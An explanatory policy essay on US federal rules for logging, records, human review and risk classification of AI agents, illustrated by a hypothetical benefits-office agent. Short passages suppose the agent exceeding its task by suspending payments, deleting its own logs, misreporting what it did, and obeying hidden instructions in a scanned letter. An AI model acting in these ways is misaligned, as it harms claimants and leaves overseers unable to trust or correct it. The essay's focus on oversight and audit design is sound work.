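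The matching rules exempt many comparisons that an agency makes using only its own records, as well as some statistical and law enforcement work. They are also designed for matches that officials plan in advance, whereas an agent with access to two databases might compare them as a quick way to finish its task. If the benefits office gave its agent another agency's payroll file, the agent could find claimants with undeclared wages and stop their payments in a single run. The office would then have carried out a match without an agreement and cut people's benefits before anyone had checked for errors, such as confusing two workers with the same name.

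## Logs and federal records

Suppose the benefits office's agent compares two databases and stops a claimant's payments. The office will need traces of the run to find out which files the agent compared, who gave it the task and whether anyone approved the result. US rules treat these traces differently depending on their purpose.

A security log is an automatically generated history of what a user, model or system did and when. Security staff use it to detect intruders and find out what they accessed or changed. A federal record is recorded information that the law requires an agency to keep until an approved schedule allows its disposal. The kind of audit trail that matters most to a claimant explains how the office reached a decision in enough detail for someone else to check it. The National Archives uses the term more loosely, for any saved history of queries and answers.

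The stopped payment needs a security log entry, a federal record and an explanation. The log should show that the agent's account changed a file. The office must keep a record because it has acted on a person's entitlement, and somebody has to be able to explain the decision because the claimant can contest it. If a clerk asks a chatbot to reword a sentence and then discards the answer, that exchange may need none of the three, because no file has changed and nobody has relied on the answer. Recent security guidance still favors logging the prompt.

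One log file can serve more than one purpose, but often not well. A security log might show that an agent's account edited case 4471 at 10:42. That entry could help trace an intruder, but it does not show why the agent made the edit.

### What agencies must log for security

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), issued as memo M-26-14, replaced the civilian logging rules on May 22, 2026. Its two goals for agencies are to notice suspicious activity as it happens and to reconstruct events after a suspected break-in. It covers systems that a company runs for an agency, which would include an AI agent on a vendor's cloud. It exempts national security systems and some other defense and intelligence systems, so much of the military's use of AI may fall outside it.

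The earlier memo, M-21-31, followed the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers entered agencies' networks through a tampered software update. That memo, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), listed the required logs in detail, from failed logins to individual database queries. M-26-14 drops that list and replaces the old tiers and retention periods with new levels and shorter periods.

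| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Retention of most logs | 12 months in active storage, then 18 months in cheaper storage | Searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12 months after creation |
| What to log | A detailed list for each type of system | Whatever supports a shorter list of activities, such as identifying who changed an item |
| Grades | Four tiers, for whole agencies | Five levels, for individual systems |
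| Checksums to detect tampering | From the "Basic" tier | From Level 3, "Advanced" |

Few agencies met the old logging standard. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) cites GAO's finding that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for the top tier. Vought argues that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

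That is a good reason to change the rules, but the shorter retention period conflicts with Vought's own warning that attackers can stay undetected "over a substantial period of time". If an intruder took over the benefits agent 15 months ago, the office could already have deleted the first three months of logs, which it would still have had under the old rules. Agencies must also keep a log longer if a records schedule requires it.

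Vought gave CISA 90 days to publish a reference architecture, or design guide, for logging systems. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, objected to rescinding the old memo before the guide existed. He expected this to give agencies a reason, for six months or more, not to budget for logging. CISA published the guide on the deadline, August 20. Agencies' logging plans were due on November 18, almost exactly six months after the old rules ended. Systems must reach Level 3 by early July 2027.

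M-26-14 mentions AI as a tool for attackers and as an aid to analyzing logs. It never mentions AI agents, but CISA's guide does. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that agencies should log users' prompts, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any user types), outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the model's lineage. Barmettler's company sells assessments of agencies' readiness for the rules, so it benefits if the task looks large. But Vought requires agencies to follow the guide, which gives the list some force.

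An agency can also get a good grade under M-26-14 despite gaps in its logs. Barmettler points out that Level 3 requires only three months of searchable logs, while the memo's own minimum is six. Level 3 also requires the planned logs from only 90% of a system's hardware and software, so an agency could reach it without the planned logs from the agent's software.

### When AI use creates a federal record

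Using an AI tool does not by itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The government's acting chief records officer sent it to agencies on August 21 (Fischer, 2026). Under the Federal Records Act, information becomes a record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and keeps it, or should keep it, as evidence of the agency's activities or for its informational value.

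Under the guidance, an agency considers factors such as whether it used the material in official business, relied on it for a decision, circulated it, or built it into its own systems. The agency also considers whether it controls the material or needs it for legal or business reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) leaves what is worth preserving to "the judgment of the agency", so two agencies could treat the same prompt differently.

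The National Archives lists audit trails among the AI materials that are likely to be federal records, but only if an agency captures them and uses them for official business, such as an investigation. Merely keeping one "does not establish that the audit trail is a federal record", according to a passage quoted in Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). An agency also hasn't necessarily received text that a vendor's platform passively stores, so an agency that leaves its AI conversations on the platform may hold no records of them.

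An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Two categories cover much short-lived AI material. An agency needs transitory records only briefly, generally for less than 180 days. According to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023), they must also not be needed as evidence of decision-making. Intermediary records are used to create a later record, such as notes that go into a report. The August guidance allows agencies to destroy them once the later record exists. The Department of Energy's *GRS FAQ 5.2* (2023), as updated in August 2026, instead sets a fixed 180-day period for electronic intermediary records, which is easier for software to apply.

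If a clerk asks a chatbot to draft a letter and deletes the result before anyone else sees it or relies on it, the draft is probably not a record. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, gives unused query results and private meeting notes as similar examples. If the clerk instead saves the draft in the case system and sends it to a supervisor for comment, it is probably a record.

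Suppose a clerk denies a claim after reading an AI summary of a 40-page medical file. The summary is very likely a record because the office relied on it, and it cannot be a transitory record because it is evidence of how the office decided. The office should also keep the prompt, since "Summarize this file" and "summarize the evidence against this claim" may produce very different summaries. If the office keeps only the medical file, an appeals officer may assume that the clerk read all 40 pages.

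The guidance is least helpful on the log an agent leaves when it works on a benefits case. It describes five common uses of AI, all of them chatbot tasks: research, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revision. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. The changed case file and the letter to the claimant are almost certainly federal records, but it is less clear whether the log of the agent's 200 steps is one.

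If a supervisor reads the agent's audit trail before approving a suspension of payments, the office has relied on the trail, so it is probably a record. If nobody reads it, the office could argue that it has merely retained an audit trail. The duty to keep the trail would then be weakest where human review was weakest, though it should surely be stronger there. Under the guidance, agencies' records policies must also protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. The trail may be the only evidence of why a claimant's payments stopped, so the office has good reason to treat it as a record from the start.

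Waiting to save a log is risky because an investigation can turn an old log into a record only if the log still exists. Qflow's *NARA says AI use doesn't automatically create federal records*, a software vendor's blog post, calls the rule "a nightmare to instrument" because the data's status depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. A claimant who complains after 13 months may find that the office deleted the security log at 12 months. To avoid this, the office can copy the relevant part of the log into the case file when it decides the claim, so that part is kept as long as the file is.

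An official said in May 2026 that the government had more than 3.4 million AI users, according to Will. Agencies cannot assess that many people's prompts one at a time, so in practice they need default rules for each kind of work.

### A log for the benefits agent

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps, decisions, data access, tool use and identity, according to the text reproduced in Prompt Risk DB. The table below applies that advice and CISA's to the benefits agent. Every log entry would also need a time and a sequence number.

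| Field | Example | Questions it answers after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated the task | Clerk 118, address changes only | Did someone with authority ask for this? Did the agent go beyond the request? |
| Model version | The exact version, and when it went into use | Did the fault begin with a new model? Which other cases did that version handle? |
| Instructions | Standing instructions, version 7, and the clerk's request | Did the agent do what it was told, and was that the mistake? |
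| Data read | Case 4471, scanned letter, page 2 | Did the agent have the right facts? Did a document contain hidden instructions? |
| Tools called | "Update address", with the new address | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Results | Change accepted, with the old and new addresses | What changed, and how can staff reverse it? |
| Approvals | Supervisor 22, at 10:41, with the screen the supervisor saw | Did a person accept this action, and on what information? |
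| Reasoning text, where available | The model's written working before the change | What explanation did the model give at the time? |

Suppose the office sends a claimant's payment card to a flat she left in 2019. The case database shows only that the agent's account changed her address. The tool call contains the old address, so the database stored what the agent sent. The data-read field shows that the agent opened a newer form and then a scanned letter from 2019. Its standing instructions were to use "the most recent document", and the office's software sorted documents by scan date.

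The model followed the office's instructions, so the office should fix them. Without that field, staff might have blamed the model and replaced it with another that made the same mistake. Staff can also search the log for other cases where the agent used a document scanned out of order, and write to those claimants before their cards go missing.

If the log had shown a letter containing hidden commands, that would have suggested that an attacker had taken control of the agent. A request from the clerk to redirect the card would have suggested misuse by a person. If the instructions and the data were both sound, the remaining possible causes would be error or misbehavior by the model, and its written reasoning might help investigators tell which. They should treat that reasoning only as a lead, because it does not always reflect what drove the model's actions.

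The model version can be difficult to record because a product name such as "ChatGPT Enterprise" doesn't identify it. OpenAI can add or replace models within that product, so the agency needs the vendor to report the exact version with every answer. The results field should also include failed attempts. If an agent tries 30 times to open a file it has no permission to read, someone should know about it even though it did no damage.

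An agency that buys a capable platform may still lack such a log. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* explains that each of the company's agent platforms has its own logging mechanism, which the customer must configure. An office that uses two of these platforms could log one agent fully and the other hardly at all.

Someone outside the technical team must also be able to read the log. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, requires law enforcement bodies to keep accurate logs and expects other people to be able to understand them (*When should we provide copies of logs to others?*, 2025). By that standard, a log made up of two hundred lines of machine code would be inadequate for a benefits appeal, even if every line were correct.

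### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of what it did, even by accident. If a clerk tells it to free up space on a full drive, it may delete old log files. An attacker who took over the agent would have a stronger reason to delete them, and so might a misbehaving model.

A log that the agent writes is also only the agent's version of events. The agent may report that it "verified the address with the claimant" when it only opened a letter. The software that carries out the agent's requests should therefore write the log, using an account that the agent cannot use. When the agent asks to change an address, this software records the request, makes the change and records the result. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA treats the outputs of AI that analyzes security logs as derived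 data, not as the authoritative record of an event. Agencies should treat an agent's summary of its own work the same way.

The software can make later changes to the log detectable by including in each entry a checksum of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 57, its checksum no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. A forger with full control of the log could recalculate every later checksum, so the office should also regularly send the latest checksum to a separate system that the forger cannot reach.

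Young's 2021 memo required most of these protections starting at its "Basic" tier. Agencies had to limit access to logs, promptly back them up to a central server or to media that cannot be rewritten, and check closed files against their checksums. They also had to alert the people responsible in near real time if logging stopped unexpectedly. M-26-14 does not require regular checksums until Level 3 and has no equally specific rule about interruptions. An agency that uses AI agents would benefit from keeping the older practices, especially the alert, because switching off a log is easier than forging one.

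None of this detects an action that the software never logged. The office can look for missing entries by comparing the agent's log with the case database's own log. If the database shows 200 changes made from the agent's account and the agent's log shows 198, somebody needs to identify the two that are missing from the agent's log.

### What logging costs, and whom it exposes

Storage was one of the main complaints about M-21-31. GovCIO Media's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reports that many federal security leaders found the memo costly and difficult to implement. Agents could make the storage problem much worse if agencies log them carelessly, because an agent's software typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If a task has 200 steps and each adds five kilobytes of text, saving only the new text takes about one megabyte. Saving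 the full input at every step takes about 100 megabytes, since each entry repeats all the earlier text. At 1,000 tasks a day, the logs would grow by about 100 gigabytes daily instead of one.

Cost is a strong argument against saving everything repeatedly, but not against keeping the log described above. CISA also advises agencies to separate data they must be able to search immediately from data that can go to cheaper storage. Staff time for checking the log probably costs more than storing it. An unchecked log can still help after a complaint, but it will not stop a fault from spreading to hundreds of cases before anyone complains.

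Privacy is a more serious objection, because a full log may contain a second copy of every medical letter the agent has read. In its chapter on *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends that logs by default include details such as the user, time, model version and system prompt version, but not the content of prompts or responses. This conflicts with CISA's advice to log both prompts and responses.

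For the benefits agent, an agency can largely support investigations while limiting the sensitive information in its logs. The letter is already in the case file, so the log can identify the document, version and page, and include a checksum to show that nobody has changed the letter since. Investigators with permission to open the case can then see what the agent read. This does not work for a clerk's free-form chat, where the prompt may be the only copy. The agency then has to choose between keeping the prompt for a fuller investigation later and leaving it out to reduce the exposure of sensitive information.

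An employee's prompt history can show what they did not know, how often they asked for help and what they thought of a supervisor. If managers use it to rate staff, people will probably ask the approved tool fewer honest questions or turn to a private one. An agent's log is less intrusive because it mostly records a machine's actions, but its approval field still records what people did. It would show, for example, that a supervisor approved 60 changes in two minutes. Investigators ought to have that information, though managers might misuse it. The agency could allow access to these logs for investigations and audits but not for routine performance reviews, and record who opens them.

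The log is also a target for attackers because it gathers details from thousands of cases in one place. According to Help Net Security, CISA calls logging "a security-critical capability" whose compromise can "blind detection" and "corrupt evidence". M-26-14 requires agencies to encrypt stored logs starting at Level 2, but it doesn't require access to be temporary and as-needed until Level 4, for which it sets no deadline. An agency that logs full prompts should restrict access this way well before it reaches Level 4.

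### Requests for prompts under information law

Members of the public can also request these logs. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain conversations that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had with ChatGPT. In one, he asked which podcasts he should appear on.

The U.S. Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request agency records, subject to exemptions. Fischer states that the August guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so it does not settle what agencies must release under FOIA. Under FOIA, courts generally ask whether an agency created or obtained the material and controlled it when the request arrived. A stored history of prompts could meet that test even if the agency does not regard it as a federal record.

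Exemptions would still generally let an agency withhold a claimant's medical details, and often the drafts and opinions that precede a decision. Standing instructions are a harder case. The public has a strong interest in knowing that an agent flags every claim with a foreign bank account, but publishing the exact threshold at which it flags a payment would help people stay below it. Releasing the instructions with such figures removed would often be a reasonable compromise.

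Prompts can also document how an agency searched for records requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The National Archives gives the example of an agency that requires its FOIA staff to keep in each case file any prompts they used to search for records with AI. If the requester sues, claiming the search was inadequate, the agency has to describe the search in a declaration to the court. For example, a prompt that asked for emails about "the ammonia inspection" may have missed every message that mentioned only the plant's name.

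The prospect of disclosure gives officials a reason to keep fewer records. The National Archives notes that some AI products let individual users turn saved history on or off. An official who expects an awkward request for records could therefore leave it off. The U.S. Army (2025) warned its staff that the same abilities that make AI useful could help people evade records, privacy and FOIA rules "on a large scale". An agency can reduce this risk by controlling the history setting centrally for any work that affects the public. Once a request is pending, the agency may not lawfully destroy the records that the request covers.

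The Privacy Act limits disclosure, but it also generally lets people see their own records, which gives claimants a more direct way to get the agent's trail in their own case. If the office has put the trail in the case file, the woman whose card went to her old flat can ask for it and see that the agent relied on a letter from 2019.

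## Rules on use and human review

A good record helps a claimant challenge a decision after an agency has made it. M-25-21, OMB's main memorandum on AI use, adds safeguards that should take effect before an agency relies on a model for decisions that seriously affect people. It classifies uses of AI, not products, so the same chatbot may face strict rules in one office and very few in another.

### What makes a use high-impact

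AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include people's privacy, civil rights, health, safety, and access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. They also include critical infrastructure, public safety, and strategic assets such as classified information.

Vought lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding who qualifies for federal benefits, looking for benefits fraud, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

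In the benefits office, a chatbot that shortens a memo is not high-impact, but an agent that stops payments clearly is. A harder case is a clerk who denies a claim after reading an AI summary of a 40-page medical file. The summary was only an aid if the clerk also read the file and based the denial on it. If the clerk read nothing else, the summary was a principal basis for the denial, even though a person signed the letter. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

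The memo replaced a 2024 Biden administration memo that had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. The older rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A summary that sways a clerk easily fits that wording but may not be a principal basis for the clerk's decision. The new list of presumed uses also omits some earlier entries on election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

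Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the 2025 inventories for Brookings, called the new test "extremely narrow as a definition" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. But that test would also cover many trivial uses, and agencies tend not to assess any use carefully when they must assess them all.

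### The seven minimum practices

An agency must adopt seven practices for each high-impact use.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real use | Run the agent on closed cases with known correct outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and likely effects on people | Estimate how many claimants would wrongly lose payments |
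| Monitoring | Keep testing, with periodic human review | Compare error rates before and after a model change |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who operate the AI | Show clerks what the summaries tend to leave out |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Let a supervisor halt the agent and restore payments |
| Appeal | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Have a person reopen the case on request |
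| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Put a comment form in decision letters |

Agencies that buy access to a commercial model rarely have its code or training data. Vought lets them test the model by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving evaluation data to the vendor and receiving the results. The first method is more reliable, since a vendor that runs the test knows the questions and has an interest in the score. Vought separately advises agencies to ensure that vendors do not train directly on test data.

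Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. This process is separate from the authorization to operate (ATO), so the benefits office needs one decision on the security of the agent's system and another on what the office uses the agent for.

M-25-21 also requires more than cloud certification does when a vendor replaces a model. For a high-impact use, the agency's monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system after deployment. The impact assessment must explain how the agency will reassess the AI after a significant modification, meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A replacement model could easily meet that definition, but the agency would have to test it to find out.

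Vought's memo is more specific about documentation than about human oversight. It requires oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" without specifying how many decisions a person must check, or how well. None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that it used AI in their case. This weakens the right to appeal, because claimants cannot dispute an AI summary they don't know about.

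Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) calls France's 2016 Digital Republic Act arguably the international gold standard. When the French government automates an administrative decision, it must notify the people affected and let them appeal to a human reviewer. The algorithm is also open to public records requests.

### Deadlines, pilots and waivers

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, one year after the memo, to document the seven practices for their high-impact uses. They had to safely stop any use that did not comply.

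Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. Vought sets no maximum length for a pilot, so a benefits office could try an agent on real claims for a year and argue that the trial was still limited.

The chief AI officer may also waive one or more practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer may not delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

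These limits are sensible, but they depend on chief AI officers, who both promote AI and decide when it can go ahead without a safeguard. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) calls them "change agents and AI advocates". That dual role makes the publication rule more important, because it lets outsiders question a weak justification.

### What agencies have reported

Agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That was 105% or about 70% more than in 2024, depending on which 2024 total is used. Part of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research and development.

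Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total. More than 85% of those already deployed lacked some required information about safeguards, though several agencies updated their entries around the April deadline. When a field was blank, the public could not tell whether the agency had skipped the safeguard or had only failed to report it.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include helping review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring plans as unfinished and the independent review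 as incomplete.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted an update nor replied. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and check their identities against a database. An error could lead to someone's detention, so test results for it would be among the most useful to the public.

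The Small Business Administration, which published its first inventory in March 2026, reported no high-impact uses. GAO found that the agency was "not consistently" following the reporting rules, according to FedScoop. In a separate review, GAO warned that agencies' use of AI was more likely to disclose sensitive data without more direction on privacy.

Waivers have been rare. The only one FedScoop described was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had already classed that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

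Agencies have much more often concluded that the rules did not apply. The 2025 inventories contain 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

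Some of these decisions were probably correct. But an agency that finds a safeguard inconvenient can avoid it more easily by deciding that the use is not high-impact than by using a waiver. That decision removes all seven practices at once, while a waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year.

### Hiring as a test of the definition

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, published its own interpretation of the definition on August 27, 2026. It did so because agencies were being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. The government takes an average of 87 days to hire someone, and its target is 80.

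*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by OPM's director, Kupor (2026), concludes that four uses of AI are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analyzing completed hiring in aggregate. He consulted OMB in developing these views, but they are not OMB's official determinations, and each agency has to make its own determination.

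Evaluating applicants is the most doubtful of the four, because screening for federal jobs is on Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. According to Kupor, an AI summary is not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the application and relies on that review. But if officials simply "ratify AI outputs", the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

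This is a better test than asking whether a human signed, but it conflicts with the reason for using AI. Suppose an office receives 400 applications and an official needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes 67 hours, while reading a one-minute AI summary of each takes less than seven. The office saves those 60 hours only if the official reads the summaries instead of the applications, and that makes the use high-impact.

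The official might reasonably read the summaries first instead and open only the applications that look promising, but would then be rejecting the other applicants based on the summaries alone. Kupor does call for particular care with recommendations to reject, and he wants agencies to establish the AI's accuracy through sampling, "sufficient to support the official's reliance". Sampling is good practice, but an official who reviews every record independently should have little need to rely on the AI.

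Kupor applies the same reasoning to AI that scores or ranks candidates. The AI's output is typically not a principal basis if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. This is easy when a rule awards five points for an engineering degree, but probably not possible when a language model gives an essay 7 out of 10, because the model's explanation of the score can be plausible without showing how the model produced it. Kupor considers the use likely to be high-impact if an official cannot review how the AI derived a score.

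In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be covered by the safeguards. He cited the evaluation of applicants as the most striking example. Kupor's conditions are stricter than that objection suggests, because an agency that followed them literally would have to treat most of the tools that really save time as high-impact.

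Anex-Ries's worry is more persuasive as a prediction of what agencies will do. An agency usually makes its determination from a description of the workflow, and nobody outside can see whether officials open the files. Under Kupor's model wording, the agency commits to revisiting its determination if an audit shows that the review is not working as documented. The agency could easily check this by logging which applications each official opened and for how long.

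Kupor also reminds agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit a use. An office unsure whether the label applies could adopt the seven practices anyway. For résumé screening, that would mean testing the tool on past applications and giving rejected applicants a way to request human review.

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a transparent process of risk scoring and impact assessment for systems that make administrative decisions, according to Schneier on Security. Because a score can fall in the middle of a scale, an AI summary that influences an official without deciding anything could receive some safeguards. Under the American test, which relies more on a single yes-or-no question, it would receive either all seven or none.

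### Can an agency classify a general-purpose agent?

Classifying AI by its use works better for a single-purpose tool, such as software that reads mammograms, than for a chatbot that thousands of employees use for whatever they like. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot in 2025, according to FedScoop. The inventory shows little about how those employees use it, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form.

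In its April 2026 inventory changes, the Energy Department relabeled two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. Neither label can be right for everything staff do with Copilot, because drafting an assessment of a colleague's performance might need special safeguards that tidying meeting notes does not.

A list of AI uses can reveal little about agents. The Defense Department counted 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. By June 2026, the department said GenAI.mil alone had hundreds of thousands of agents.

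An agent can also change its own use partway through a task. Suppose the benefits office assigns its agent to update addresses and classifies this as low-risk. While checking an address, the agent finds a payroll record that suggests undeclared wages, and it suspends the claimant's payments. It is now deciding eligibility, which is on Vought's list, and nobody has assessed it for that use. Vought recognizes that AI can make a consequential decision without anyone noticing, for instance when it "silently declines to take an action", as an agent would if it skipped a difficult case and never returned to it.

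The office could instead classify the agent by the most serious action that its permissions allow. An agent that can suspend payments would be high-impact even if its instructions cover only addresses, while one that can change only the address field could stay in a lower category. Many agents with broad access would then count as high-impact, including some that never do anything important, but this would give offices a good reason to remove permissions the agent does not need. The classification would also be based on permissions, which an assessor can check.

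### The missing policy for national security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its high-impact rules. The Defense Department has no such general exemption. If a military personnel office used AI on an ordinary unclassified system to recommend promotions, it would have to follow the seven practices.

The Biden administration wrote a counterpart for the excluded systems, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which fulfilled part of a presidential memorandum on AI in national security. In June 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, which rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework.

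Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a replacement policy. The White House wanted the policy to include reporting requirements and to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate.

No public version of the policy appears to exist as of early December. Agencies may have received it without publication, and NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex. Until the policy is public, outsiders cannot tell whether an intelligence agency must test an AI agent before using it to put someone on a watchlist, or who could waive the test.

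Agencies' own rules apply in the meantime, including the Defense Department's principles for responsible AI. GAO found that the office responsible for carrying out those principles has problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define roles in the forum where officials are supposed to resolve such issues, and how often the forum meets. A department that has not settled these basics will probably struggle to oversee AI agents closely.

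### Three ways to keep a person involved

Vought requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" without defining the terms. A person can approve each action before it happens, supervise the AI and stop it if necessary, or review its decisions afterwards. Officials often call all of these "a human in the loop", although the three prevent different harms and differ widely in cost.

Approval before the agent acts gives the most protection, provided the reviewer has time to think. Suppose the benefits agent completes 1,000 tasks a day, and each ends with one change to a case file and one letter. Checking these items at a minute each would take 33 hours a day, or more than four people. Spending ten seconds on each of the agent's 200 steps per task would take about 70 people. Supervisors therefore can't realistically approve every step, but they may be able to approve every suspension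 of payments.

Supervision needs fewer staff because one person can watch many tasks. NSPM-11 sets a similar standard for national security agencies, whose AI must be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed". The weakness of supervision is that an agent can repeat a mistake before anyone notices. At 1,000 tasks a day, the agent finishes one about every 30 seconds, so a supervisor who needs ten minutes to notice a fault will stop it after about 20 mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent is entering wrong addresses, because staff can correct 20 records, but much worse if it is emailing medical letters to strangers.

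Audits, complaints and appeals provide accountability after a decision has been made. They are often sufficient for routine work that staff can reverse. But restoring a stopped payment does not undo an eviction that followed, and appeals reveal only the errors that somebody notices and has the energy to contest.

Vought accepts that prior approval is sometimes impractical, and gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. Few office tasks are that urgent. A benefits agent seldom has to suspend a payment within seconds, so speed is a weak reason for skipping the supervisor's approval.

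### When there are too few reviewers

Some agencies may not have the staff for human review. At a conference on October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". The department had lost staff and contract support, he said, and "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

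Rojas wants agents to do the work "and then report back to us". He would let them run without human supervision only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous network monitoring. This combination of technical limits and accountability afterwards is reasonable for low-risk work. However, network monitoring shows which systems an agent contacted, and would be unlikely to reveal that the agent had misread a farmer's loan application.

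Rojas was giving his own view, and he did not say whether he meant high-impact uses, for which M-25-21 still requires human oversight. A department could seek a waiver by arguing that hiring reviewers would unacceptably impede critical operations, and it would then have to publish that reason. Openly seeking a waiver would be better than keeping a reviewer who has no time to review.

Other officials at the conference described different approaches. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that it can trust their output, and it monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building a shared system for deploying AI with its data and financial policies already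 in place. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers how to use AI tools and how not to.

Each of these approaches helps, but only Phogat's has a person check for mistaken outputs before they reach the public. Limiting the choice of models, for example, makes errors easier to predict, but someone still has to catch them.

An agency can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch, though M-25-21 does not explicitly require this. People who check a machine's work tend to trust it more as correct results accumulate, and a supervisor who has approved 500 good changes has some reason to expect the next one to be good. The benefits office could mix 50 deliberate errors into a month of proposed changes, count how many the supervisors catch, and remove the rest before they take effect.

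Suppose the supervisors catch 30 of the 50. If the agent gets 2% of its 1,000 daily address changes wrong, it makes 20 mistakes a day. Supervisors would stop about 12 of them, and eight would reach claimants. The office could repeat the test, first giving supervisors ten seconds for each change and then a full minute. If the longer check catches far more errors, the office has a strong case for more staff. If the difference is small, it should probably spend the money on preventing errors, or have supervisors check only the changes that could do the most harm.

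## Permissions and identity for AI agents

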